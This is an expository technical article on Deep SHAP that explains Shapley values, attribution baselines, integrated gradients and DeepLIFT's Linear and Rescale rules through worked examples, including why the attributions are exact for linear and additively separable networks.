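# Deep SHAP and the link between Shapley values and DeepLIFT in non-linear networks

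## What do Shapley values and DeepLIFT each compute?

Deep SHAP explains a single output of a neural network, such as its "cat" score for a photograph, by giving each input feature (here each pixel) a number for its share in that output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built it from two older methods, the Shapley value and DeepLIFT. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures), developed at Stanford University, passes shares of the output backwards through a network, layer by layer, until they reach the input.

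The Shapley value has an exact definition but is usually impractical to compute for a network of ordinary size. DeepLIFT needs one backward pass, but Lundberg and Lee describe its original rules as intuitive and heuristically chosen. Deep SHAP relies on the claim that scores like DeepLIFT's approximate Shapley values.

### Attributions and baselines

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a network $f$ with $n$ input features. An attribution method takes an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline input $x'$, and returns a list $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$, the attribution of $x_i$, is the contribution of $x_i$ to the output $f(x)$. A doctor might use the list to see which part of a retinal scan led a network to its diagnosis. Developers use it to catch mistakes. For example, Sundararajan and his co-authors found a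 question-sorting network that used the word "charles" as evidence that a question had a yes-or-no answer.

Saying that a feature caused an outcome requires comparing that outcome with what would have happened without the feature. But a trained network can't run with a feature missing, because its input has a fixed number of slots and each must hold a value. So the user picks a baseline input, and a feature counts as absent when it takes its baseline value.

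The choice of baseline depends on the problem. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition, and for text they replace each word with a vector of zeros. They advise checking that the network's score on the baseline is close to zero, but say that a low score isn't enough. Tiny, carefully designed changes to a picture of a microscope could bring its score for "elephant" to zero, and attributions measured against that picture would then reflect its peculiarities as well as those of the input. In the main DeepLIFT paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) use all zeros for handwritten digits, where zero is the background colour. For DNA sequences they use the expected frequency of each of the four letters. They advise users to ask what they want to measure differences against.

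Zero is sometimes a bad baseline. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) points out that in manometry, which records pressure in the digestive tract, a missing muscle contraction shows up as low readings. An all-zero baseline would therefore represent illness.

The choice of baseline can also be useful. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a rejected loan applicant, who probably wants to hear about things that can change. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets no attribution, and the explanation covers only the other features. But an attribution is then meaningful only relative to its baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), which tests attribution methods on a small chaotic weather-like system, warns that an "important" variable may simply be the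 one farthest from the baseline.

### The game and its Shapley values

Once there is a baseline, explaining an output becomes a problem of the kind that Shapley studied. The features are the players. A coalition $S$ is a subset of them, and its value is the network's output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and all the others stay at the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{N \setminus S})$$

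Here $N$ is the set of all features. The empty coalition has the value $f(x')$ and the full coalition has the value $f(x)$, so the Shapley values divide the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features. Sundararajan and Najmi call the resulting attributions Baseline Shapley. It is common to average over several baselines, but the definitions that follow need only one.

Now switch the features on one at a time, in some order. Each feature changes the output by some amount when its turn comes, and that amount is its marginal contribution in that order. The Shapley value of a feature is its marginal contribution averaged over all $n!$ orders. Many orders put the same features ahead of feature $i$, and grouping them gives the usual formula:

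$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

A small game shows the whole calculation. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. ReLU, the rectified linear unit, is a standard non-linear component of neural networks: it returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Take the input $(3, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. With both features off, the output is 0. With only $x_1$ on it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3) = 3$. With only $x_2$ on it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 0$, and with both on it is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2) = 2$. Two features allow two orders:

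| Order | $x_1$ adds | $x_2$ adds |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | $3 - 0 = 3$ | $2 - 3 = -1$ |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | $2 - 0 = 2$ | $0 - 0 = 0$ |
| Average | $2.5$ | $-0.5$ |

The Shapley values are 2.5 for $x_1$ and −0.5 for $x_2$, and they add up to 2, the change in the output. Alone, $x_1$ adds 3 and $x_2$ adds nothing, but together they add only 2, because $x_2$ lowers the output only if $x_1$ is already on. The missing 1 is an interaction, a part of the change that appears only when both features change, and the Shapley value splits it equally between them.

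The Shapley value has four attractive properties, and it is the only division rule that has all of them.

- Efficiency: the values add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. This holds in every single order, because the steps lead from the baseline output to the actual one, so it also holds for the average.
- Symmetry: two features that would add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get the same value.
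- Linearity: if a function is a weighted sum of two others, each feature's value is the same weighted sum of its values for those two.
- Null player: a feature that changes no coalition's output gets zero.

Shapley needed only three axioms. In the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* entry, efficiency applies to any group of players that determines the outcome of the game by itself, so null players must have a value of zero without a separate axiom.

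Symmetry is easy to overlook. If we always switched on $x_1$ first and didn't average over orders, the game above would yield 3 and −1. That rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null-player property, but the choice of order is arbitrary. Lundberg and Lee state a version of the uniqueness result without symmetry, which they regard as redundant given their other conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi dispute this with a counterexample of the same kind, essentially the product $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with every feature going from 0 to 1. A fixed order gives all the credit to whichever feature comes last, although the three are interchangeable and their Shapley values are one third each. The counterexample looks sound, and keeping symmetry as a condition fixes the problem.

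A more serious limit is that the uniqueness result applies only after someone has chosen the game. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a different $v(S)$, the average output over the data given that the features in $S$ have their actual values. In that game, correlated features can share credit for an effect that only one of them has. For the function $f = y^2$, Sundararajan and Najmi construct data in which an unused second feature $x$ gets the same attribution as $y$. This can't happen in the single-baseline game, because changing an unused feature doesn't change any coalition's output.

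### The cost of exact values

The exact formula requires the network's output on every coalition, and $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. The ReLU game needed four evaluations. Twenty features need about a million, and a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels would need $2^{784}$. Averaging over a random sample of orders reduces the number, but even one order takes about one evaluation per feature, or 10,000 for an image of 100 by 100 pixels. Many of those evaluations would also be on mixtures of input and baseline that are unlike anything in the training data.

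There is probably no general shortcut for computing Shapley values. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that computing them is intractable for several types of neural network, even in the single-baseline game, the simplest variant they consider. These proofs cover the worst case, so a particular network may still be manageable. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, exploit this with an algorithm that sorts coalitions into groups and computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds for each group. If a group's bounds meet, the algorithm doesn't need to enumerate the group's members.

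In tests by Boetius and colleagues on tabular data, plain enumeration ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte graphics processor beyond about $2^{20}$ coalitions. The new algorithm found exact values for up to $2^{25}$ coalitions, where it typically took a little over five minutes per input. On one image of a digit, divided into 64 blocks, it found exact values for all $2^{64}$ coalitions in 34 seconds because the output was constant across many of them. However, 64 blocks are still much coarser than an image's individual pixels.

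### Why a gradient is not enough

A neural network's gradient also provides information about its features, and it takes much less computation than Shapley values. The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each feature, and backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, computes all of these slopes in one backward pass. In a linear model, the slope is the feature's coefficient, and people have long explained such models by multiplying each coefficient by the feature's value. An obvious way to extend this to networks is to multiply each feature's slope by its value.

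The gradient method fails wherever a unit has saturated, meaning its output has gone flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. It rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays at 1. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes from 0 to 1, and only $x$ could have caused this change. But the slope at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ an attribution of zero.

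Gradients and removing one feature at a time both fail on a two-feature example in Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper. The output of their small network rises with $i_1 + i_2$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. At $i_1 = i_2 = 1$, the gradient for each feature is zero. Setting either feature back to zero doesn't change the output either, because the other feature alone keeps the sum at 1. Both methods therefore assign zero importance to each feature. The Shapley values are one half each, because the feature added first produces the entire rise, and each feature comes first in one of the two possible orders.

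One repair is to use many gradients. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors propose, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the way and multiplies the average by the feature's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

These attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, and in practice 20 to 300 gradient computations usually approximate the integral well.

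Integrated gradients generally gives different results from Shapley values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(5,1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi get 180 and 36 from integrated gradients, against Shapley values of 170 and 46. Both pairs add up to 216. Integrated gradients also satisfies versions of all four properties in the list above. When features can vary continuously, those properties alone no longer determine a single method, so separating the two requires further axioms.

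### DeepLIFT's contributions and multipliers

At each unit of the network separately, DeepLIFT replaces the gradient at a point with the average slope between the baseline and the input.

DeepLIFT first runs two forward passes through the network, one on the baseline and one on the actual input, and records the value of every unit in each. The DeepLIFT papers call a unit's value on the baseline its reference activation. If a unit has the value $t$ on the input and $t^0$ on the baseline, its difference from reference is $\Delta t = t - t^0$. The rest of the procedure divides up these differences.

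Let $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ be units that between them determine $t$, with none to spare. DeepLIFT assigns each a contribution $C_{x_i t}$, the part of $\Delta t$ that it ascribes to $\Delta x_i$, and requires that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{x_i t} = \Delta t.$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this summation-to-delta. When the $x_i$ are the input features and $t$ is the network's output, it is the same as the efficiency property. Many different attributions can satisfy it. In the ReLU game, 2 and 0 would, and so would 100 and −98. *MambaLIFT* (2026), a similar method for a family of image models, describes such completeness as an accounting property, which by itself guarantees neither a unique attribution nor a faithful one.

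It also makes the choice of output matter. For example, a network might add two features and then apply a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. With both features at a baseline of 0, the output is 0.5. If $x_1$ rises to 100, the output rises to almost exactly 1, so $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. If $x_2$ also rises to 100, the output hardly changes, but the two features now share the 0.5, so the contribution of $x_1$ drops to 0.25 even though $x_1$ hasn't changed. Shapley values would drop in the same way. Shrikumar and her co-authors therefore prefer to explain the sum that goes into the sigmoid, where $x_1$ contributes 100 in both cases.

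To carry contributions across layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change that caused it:

$$m_{xt} = \frac{C_{xt}}{\Delta x}$$

The multiplier is similar to a partial derivative, but it uses a finite step instead of an infinitesimal one. In the saturated example, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, $x$ is the only feature, so summation-to-delta fixes its contribution at 1. The feature changes by 2, so its multiplier is one half, while the derivative at the input is zero.

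Multipliers obey a chain rule of the same form as the one for derivatives. Take input features $x_i$, a hidden layer of units $y_j$ and an output $z$. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, the first DeepLIFT paper, assume that a feature inherits credit in proportion: if $x_i$ accounts for a third of the change in $y_j$, it receives a third of $y_j$'s contribution to $z$. Adding this up over the hidden units gives

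$$C_{x_i z} = \sum_j \frac{C_{x_i y_j}}{\Delta y_j}\, C_{y_j z}.$$

By the definition of a multiplier, $C_{y_j z} = m_{y_j z}\,\Delta y_j$. The $\Delta y_j$ cancel, and dividing both sides by $\Delta x_i$ leaves the chain rule:

$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}$$

The totals still come out right. Multiply each $m_{x_i z}$ by $\Delta x_i$ and add over the features:

$$\sum_i m_{x_i z}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z} \sum_i m_{x_i y_j}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z$$

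So if summation-to-delta holds at every layer, it holds for the whole network. Applying DeepLIFT's chain rule backwards from the output, as for a gradient, gives the multipliers of all features in one pass. Unlike the chain rule for derivatives, which is a theorem about functions, DeepLIFT's version follows from the assumption of proportional inheritance, which is a choice about how to assign credit. The proof shows that credit assigned this way adds up to the right totals, but it does not use coalitions or feature orders.

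What remains is to find the multipliers for each single step, from a unit to its immediate inputs. For weighted sums this is easy. Let $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, as in a dense or convolutional layer before its non-linearity. Subtract the same expression at the baseline and the constant $b$ disappears:

$$\Delta y = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta x_i$$

The Linear rule follows directly from this equation. Each input contributes $C_{x_i y} = w_i\,\Delta x_i$, and its multiplier is its weight $w_i$. The rule assigns no contribution to the constant. The 2017 paper separates positive and negative contributions when it states the rule, but this makes a difference only at non-linear units.

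In the ReLU game, the first step is the weighted sum $h = x_1 - x_2$, which goes from 0 at the baseline to 2 at the input. The multipliers are 1 and −1, and the contributions to $h$ are 3 and −1. The second step is the ReLU, and DeepLIFT offers a choice of two rules for such units, Rescale and RevealCancel.

DeepLIFT and the single-baseline game thus divide the same quantity, $f(x) - f(x')$, among the same features, and they define an absent feature in the same way. Lundberg and Lee noticed the correspondence, and Shrikumar and colleagues accept it in their 2017 paper, where they describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley values. But a later review, *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), classes DeepLIFT's scores as biased estimates and attributes the bias to the chain rule and to approximations at individual units. Both descriptions leave open when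 one backward pass closely approximates the result of $2^n$ evaluations, and whether the two are ever equal.

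## Why is the answer exact in a linear network?

DeepLIFT's contributions equal the Shapley values in a network without non-linear units. Every unit in such a network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, possibly plus a constant. A linear network has little practical use because its layers reduce to a single weighted sum, but it makes both the chain rule for multipliers and the Shapley formula easy to work out in full. Lundberg and Lee also assumed a linear network when they first described DeepLIFT as an approximation of Shapley values.

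### Adding up network paths

A network path is a chain of connections that leads from an input feature to the output, through one unit in each layer. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, point out that in a fully linear network these paths yield the exact Shapley value of a feature. Multiply the weights along each of the feature's network paths, add up the products, and multiply the sum by the feature's change from the baseline:

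$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \sum_{p \in P_i} \; \prod_{w \in p} w$$

Here $P_i$ is the set of network paths from feature $i$ to the output. Take a small network with two features, two hidden units and one output:

$$h_1 = x_1 + 2x_2, \qquad h_2 = 3x_1 - x_2, \qquad y = 2h_1 - h_2$$

Let both features rise from 0 to 1. There are four network paths:

| Network path | Product of weights |
|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$ | $1 \times 2 = 2$ |
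| $x_1 \to h_2 \to y$ | $3 \times (-1) = -3$ |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to y$ | $2 \times 2 = 4$ |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to y$ | $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$ |

The sums are −1 for $x_1$ and 5 for $x_2$. They add up to 4, which is how much the output rises, since $h_1$ goes up by 3 and $h_2$ by 2, and $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$.

To see why these are Shapley values, substitute the hidden units into $y$. The result is $2(x_1 + 2x_2) - (3x_1 - x_2) = -x_1 + 5x_2$. Each network path supplies one term of this expansion, so the path sum of a feature is simply its coefficient once the network has collapsed into a single formula. The same holds for any number of layers, and every linear network comes down to $f(x) = b + \sum_i c_i x_i$, where $c_i$ is the path sum of feature $i$. Now switch on feature $i$ when the members of some coalition $S$ are already on. Only the term $c_i x_i$ changes:

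$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) = c_i\,(x_i - x_i')$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $S$, so the feature makes the same marginal contribution in every order. The average over all $n!$ orders therefore equals that contribution. In the example, $x_1$ lowers the output by 1 whether it comes first (from 0 to −1) or second (from 5 to 4).

The product along a single path depends on how the network is wired. The path through $h_2$ gives −3 here, but another linear network could compute $-x_1 + 5x_2$ with different hidden units and different path products. Only the sum over paths has to stay the same. Sundararajan and colleagues say that an attribution method has implementation invariance if it gives the same attributions for any two networks that compute the same function. They show that DeepLIFT lacks this property in general, but it holds in linear networks.

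### What the chain rule saves

Listing the network paths soon becomes impractical because each layer multiplies their number. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, a single feature has a million paths to the output. A fourth such layer would increase that to 100 million.

DeepLIFT's chain rule gets the same sum by working backwards from the output. In the example, the multipliers of the hidden units are their weights, 2 and −1. One step further back, the rule gives

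$$m_{x_1 y} = 1 \times 2 + 3 \times (-1) = -1, \qquad m_{x_2 y} = 2 \times 2 + (-1) \times (-1) = 5.$$

With one hidden layer, this is just the path sum. In deeper networks, the backward pass saves work because once it reaches a unit, that unit's multiplier already sums all the network paths from there to the output, and every unit in the layer before can reuse it. The work therefore grows with the number of connections rather than the number of paths. If the network with three hidden layers has 100 features, it has 30,100 connections and 100 million paths.

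In a linear network, the ordinary gradient equals DeepLIFT's multiplier. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the derivative of an output as a sum over network paths, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its non-linear units. A linear network has no non-linear units, so each path contributes only the product of its weights, as it does in DeepLIFT's multiplier. The formula also covers convolutional layers, because missing connections count as weights of zero.

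Chen, Lundberg and Lee's 2019 paper writes the backward step in terms of credit instead of weights. Each hidden unit has an attribution $\phi(h_j)$, and a feature receives its part of it through the ratio of that attribution to the unit's change:

$$\phi(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{\phi(h_j)}{\Delta h_j}\, w_{ij}\, \Delta x_i$$

For $x_1$ this gives $\tfrac{6}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{-2}{2} \times 3 = -1$, as before. But the division fails if a hidden unit doesn't change. If the features rise by 1 and 3 instead, $h_2$ stays at zero, because $3 \times 1 - 3 = 0$, and its ratio is 0/0. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, set such ratios to zero. Here that would give 2 and 12, while the Shapley values are −1 and 15. Both pairs add up to 14, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake. The paper's matrix proof that its method is exact for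 chains of linear models doesn't account for this exception.

DeepLIFT's Linear rule takes the multiplier from the weight, so it never has to divide by a unit's change, which can be zero. Shrikumar and colleagues noted that a unit with no net change may contain a positive and a negative part that cancelled each other, in which case a multiplier of zero would give neither part any credit.

### Paths through input space

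A path here is a continuous route through input space from the baseline to the input, not a chain of connections in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues define one attribution method for each path $\gamma$. It gives each feature the sum, along the path, of the output's slope with respect to that feature times the feature's change. Integrated gradients uses the straight line. The Shapley value is the average of these attributions over $n!$ paths, one for each order in which the features can be changed one at a time.

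In a linear model, the slope with respect to feature $i$ is $c_i$ everywhere. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input,

$$\int_0^1 c_i\, \frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = c_i\,\bigl[\gamma_i(1) - \gamma_i(0)\bigr] = c_i\,(x_i - x_i').$$

The route can wander as much as it likes, because only its two ends count.

In a non-linear model, unlike a linear one, the attributions can depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(1, 3)$. Along the straight line between them, $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two, so integrated gradients gives it the whole rise of 1 and gives $x_2$ nothing. If the features move one at a time, the minimum stays at zero until the second one moves, so whichever moves last gets all the credit. Shapley values average over the two orders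 and give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one result over the other somewhat subjective.

### Where the methods agree

Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values Approximation*, state the general result. On a linear model with a baseline of zero, four cheaper methods all produce exact Shapley values:

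- Occlusion sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the output falls. This is the feature's marginal contribution when it comes last, and in a linear model it would be the same in any other position.
- Gradient × input multiplies the slope $c_i$ by the value $x_i$.
- Integrated gradients averages a slope that never changes.
- DeepLIFT chains weights together until they make $c_i$.

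Gradient × input needs a baseline of zero because it has no setting for any other. If both features in the example rise from a baseline of 1 to 2, gradient × input gives −2 and 10, but the Shapley values are still −1 and 5. Multiplying the slope by the feature's change instead of its value corrects this. The other three methods need no correction if they all use the same baseline.

Even in a linear model, an input's attribution depends on its value as well as its slope. In the 2017 paper by Ancona and colleagues, a model predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The slopes show that the next dollar would add almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second, the first accounts for \$105,000 of the predicted capital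 and the second for \$10,000.

A trained network can come close to this ideal case. In the 2017 paper, Ancona and colleagues tested whether attributions predict the effect of removing several features at once. For each input and group size, they drew 100 random groups of features, set each group to zero, and correlated the change in the output with the sum of the group's attributions. One of their networks, with a single hidden layer of 250 ReLU units, classified film reviews as positive or negative. The correlation was at its maximum for almost all group sizes, and all the methods agreed. The researchers concluded that each word contributed to the score more or less independently of its context. A ReLU network can behave this way if few of its units switch on or off as words are added or removed.

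They also trained a recurrent network, which multiplies some of its internal values together, on the same reviews. It reached the same accuracy, 87.3%, but DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave different results on it, so accuracy doesn't show whether a network is nearly linear.

### Linear SHAP

The results so far use a single baseline, whereas the game behind Lundberg and Lee's SHAP values averages the output over the data. For a linear model $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$ whose features are statistically independent, this amounts to replacing each absent feature by its mean:

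$$v(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i x_i + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j\, E[x_j]$$

Switching on feature $i$ replaces $w_i E[x_i]$ with $w_i x_i$, whatever else is on. The attributions are therefore

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i]).$$

Lundberg and Lee call this Linear SHAP and credit the observation to earlier work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. It is the single-baseline result with the average input as the baseline. For a linear model, averaging the results over many baselines would give the same answer.

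The 2017 paper misprints one part of the result. A SHAP explanation starts from a base value $\phi_0$ and adds the attributions to reach $f(x)$. The paper gives $\phi_0 = b$, but efficiency requires

$$\phi_0 = b + \sum_i w_i\, E[x_i],$$

which is the average output. Suppose that the features of $-x_1 + 5x_2$ have means of 2 and 1, and take the input $(3, 2)$. The output is 7, the attributions are −1 and 5, and the average output is 3. Starting from 3, the attributions lead to 7 as they should. Starting from $b$, which is zero here, they lead only to 4. The printed version is right only when the terms $w_i E[x_i]$ add up to zero, for instance because someone has centred all the features. It is almost certainly a slip, since a figure caption in the same paper describes the base value correctly as the expected output. The attributions themselves are unaffected.

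The independence assumption matters more, because when features are correlated, the order in which they are added can affect their credit even in a linear model. Let $f = x_1$, and suppose that a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Whichever feature is added first gets all the credit. SHAP values average over the orders, so they split the credit equally, although the formula gives $x_2$ none.

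### Interactions are the obstacle, not curvature

In the same caption, Lundberg and Lee say that the order of features matters when the model is non-linear or the features are dependent. The claim about non-linear models is too broad. Ancona and colleagues similarly claimed in 2017 that their methods can predict the effect of removing every group of features only if the model is linear. Their proof assumes that every non-linear model has two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of the effects of removing each one separately.

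A non-linear function can have attributions that don't depend on the order in which inputs are removed. For example, take $f = x_1^2 + x_2$ with a baseline of zero and an input of $(3, 1)$. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 9, removing $x_2$ lowers it by 1, and removing both lowers it by 10, so the attributions are 9 and 1 in either order.

What matters is whether the function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of functions of single features:

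$$f(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

The $g_i$ can be as curved as one likes. Switching on feature $i$ always adds $g_i(x_i) - g_i(x_i')$, because no other term contains $x_i$. The converse also holds, within the game. If each feature adds the same amount $\phi_i$ to every coalition, then switching the features on one by one shows that $v(S) = v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i$, which leaves no room for interactions. For two features the interaction is

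$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset),$$

and the order is irrelevant exactly when this is zero. In the game with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ it was $2 - 3 - 0 + 0 = -1$. The condition concerns only the $2^n$ mixtures of one input with one baseline, so a network may satisfy it for some inputs and not for others. Where it holds, a single order is enough to find every Shapley value, which takes $n + 1$ evaluations instead of $2^n$.

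The product $x_1 x_2$ is the opposite case. It has no curvature in either feature, because it is linear in each when the other is fixed. But if the features change from 0 to 1 one at a time, the product rises only at the second change, so the order determines which feature gets credit for the whole increase.

Only some of the methods that agree on linear models are exact for every separable model. Occlusion is, and so is integrated gradients, because the slope of $g_i$ depends only on $x_i$ and integrating it gives the change in $g_i$. Gradient × input is not exact. For $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 3$, it multiplies the slope of 6 by 3 and gives 18 instead of 9. DeepLIFT is exact if the network computes each $g_i$ in a separate branch, because summation-to-delta then assigns the branch's entire contribution to its only feature. If the features mix in hidden units and their interactions cancel only later,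 DeepLIFT can fail to account for the cancellation.

In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) write the attributions of fourteen methods as weighted sums of independent effects, which involve one feature each, and interaction effects. In one of their examples, a scene classifier's score for "study room" is 3 if there is a book, plus 2 if there is a book, a desk and a lamp, so the score is 5 when all three are present. The Shapley value gives the book its independent effect of 3 and a third of the interaction, or about 3.67. Occlusion gives each object the entire interaction, so the book gets 5 and the desk and the lamp get 2 each, for a total of 9. Without the interaction, both methods would give the book 3 and the others nothing.

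Averaging over data preserves the result for separable functions, which statisticians call generalized additive models. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove that Shapley values recover the single-feature functions of such a model. Each attribution is $g_i(x_i)$ minus its average. This holds even for dependent features, provided that the averaging fills in absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. A plot of a feature's Shapley values against its actual values then forms a single curve. In Bordt and von Luxburg's plot for age in a nearest-neighbour model of income, the points instead scatter around a curve, because each person's other features also affect age's Shapley value.

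Neural networks usually aren't separable, because a standard layer mixes its inputs before applying the non-linearity. For example, with an input of $(3, 1)$ and a baseline of $(0, 0)$ again, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ both go from 0 to 2, but their attributions differ. The first function applies a ReLU to each feature separately, so the attributions are 3 and −1 whichever feature changes first. The second subtracts before applying the ReLU, so the effect of $x_2$ depends on whether $x_1$ has already changed from 0 to 3, and the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

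## How does DeepLIFT's Rescale rule treat a non-linear unit?

The Rescale rule gives all inputs of a non-linear unit the same multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in the weighted sum that enters it. In effect, the rule treats the unit as linear, with the slope of the straight line between its baseline and actual states. The contributions always add up to the change in the unit's output, but they can differ from the Shapley values even at a single ReLU with two inputs.

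### One slope for every input

An activation function such as ReLU, the sigmoid or tanh takes one number $h$, the pre-activation, and returns $y = g(h)$. Since $h$ is the only input, summation-to-delta leaves no choice. The whole change in the output must go to $h$:

$$C_{hy} = \Delta y, \qquad m_{hy} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h}$$

This step involves no approximation, because in a game with one player the Shapley value is also $\Delta y$.

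The approximation enters one step further back. The pre-activation is usually a weighted sum, $h = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, to which the Linear rule applies. Chaining the two multipliers gives

$$C_{x_i y} = w_i\,\Delta x_i\,\frac{\Delta y}{\Delta h} = \frac{w_i\,\Delta x_i}{\sum_j w_j\,\Delta x_j}\,\Delta y.$$

An input that accounts for a third of the change in $h$ gets a third of the change in $y$. If some inputs push $h$ up and others push it down, an input's fraction can be negative or greater than one. Chen and colleagues (2019) describe the rule in two steps. It finds the exact value for the non-linear function, then passes that value back linearly. They call the second step "clearly an approximation" and justify it on the grounds that it is fast and the attributions add up to the correct total.

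Ancona and colleagues showed in 2017 that the Rescale rule amounts to ordinary backpropagation with $\Delta y / \Delta h$ in place of the derivative $g'(h)$ at every activation function. A programmer can therefore implement the rule by overriding only that derivative in a standard software library.

The ratio becomes numerically unstable when $\Delta h$ is close to zero, so Shrikumar and colleagues then use the derivative of $g$ at the baseline, which is the limit of the ratio as $\Delta h$ shrinks. This also covers inputs whose effects cancel. For example, if the unit computes $\tanh(x_1 - x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(2,2)$, the pre-activation doesn't change. The slope of tanh at zero is 1, so the rule gives contributions of 2 and −2. This is better than giving both features zero, but the contributions are too large. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, neither feature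 can change the output by more than 1 when the other is at its baseline, and the Shapley values are about 0.96 and −0.96.

### Saturation and thresholds

The Rescale rule repairs two failures of the gradient. The first is the saturated network from Shrikumar and colleagues' paper,

$$y = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - i_1 - i_2),$$

with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,1)$. The pre-activation falls from 1 to −1, so $\Delta h = -2$. The ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0. Its multiplier is therefore $(-1)/(-2) = \tfrac12$, although its derivative at the input is zero. Each feature enters the pre-activation with a weight of −1, and the ReLU enters the output with a weight of −1, so each feature's multiplier is $(-1) \times \tfrac12 \times (-1) = \tfrac12$. Both features rise by 1 and get 0.5 each, exactly their Shapley values.

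The second failure occurs at thresholds. The unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$ outputs zero until $x$ exceeds 10. At $x = 10.1$ its output is 0.1 and its slope is 1, so gradient × input gives $x$ a score of 10.1, and the constant must contribute −10 for the total to match the output. At $x = 9.9$ the score is zero, so a change of 0.2 in $x$ changes the score by about 10. With a baseline of 0, the Rescale multiplier at $x = 10.1$ is $0.1/10.1$, so $x$ contributes 0.1 and the constant contributes nothing. The contribution of $x$ grows continuously from zero as $x$ passes the threshold.

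Shrikumar and colleagues saw the threshold problem in a trained network. They inserted motifs, short patterns to which proteins bind, into simulated DNA sequences and trained the network to detect them. They compared each motif's score with the strength of its match. Gradient × input rose suddenly at a certain strength and barely distinguished stronger matches from one another, while DeepLIFT's scores rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, however, integrated gradients did no better than gradient × input, although it too corrects for both saturation and thresholds. They took this as a sign that these two problems cause little trouble on that dataset.

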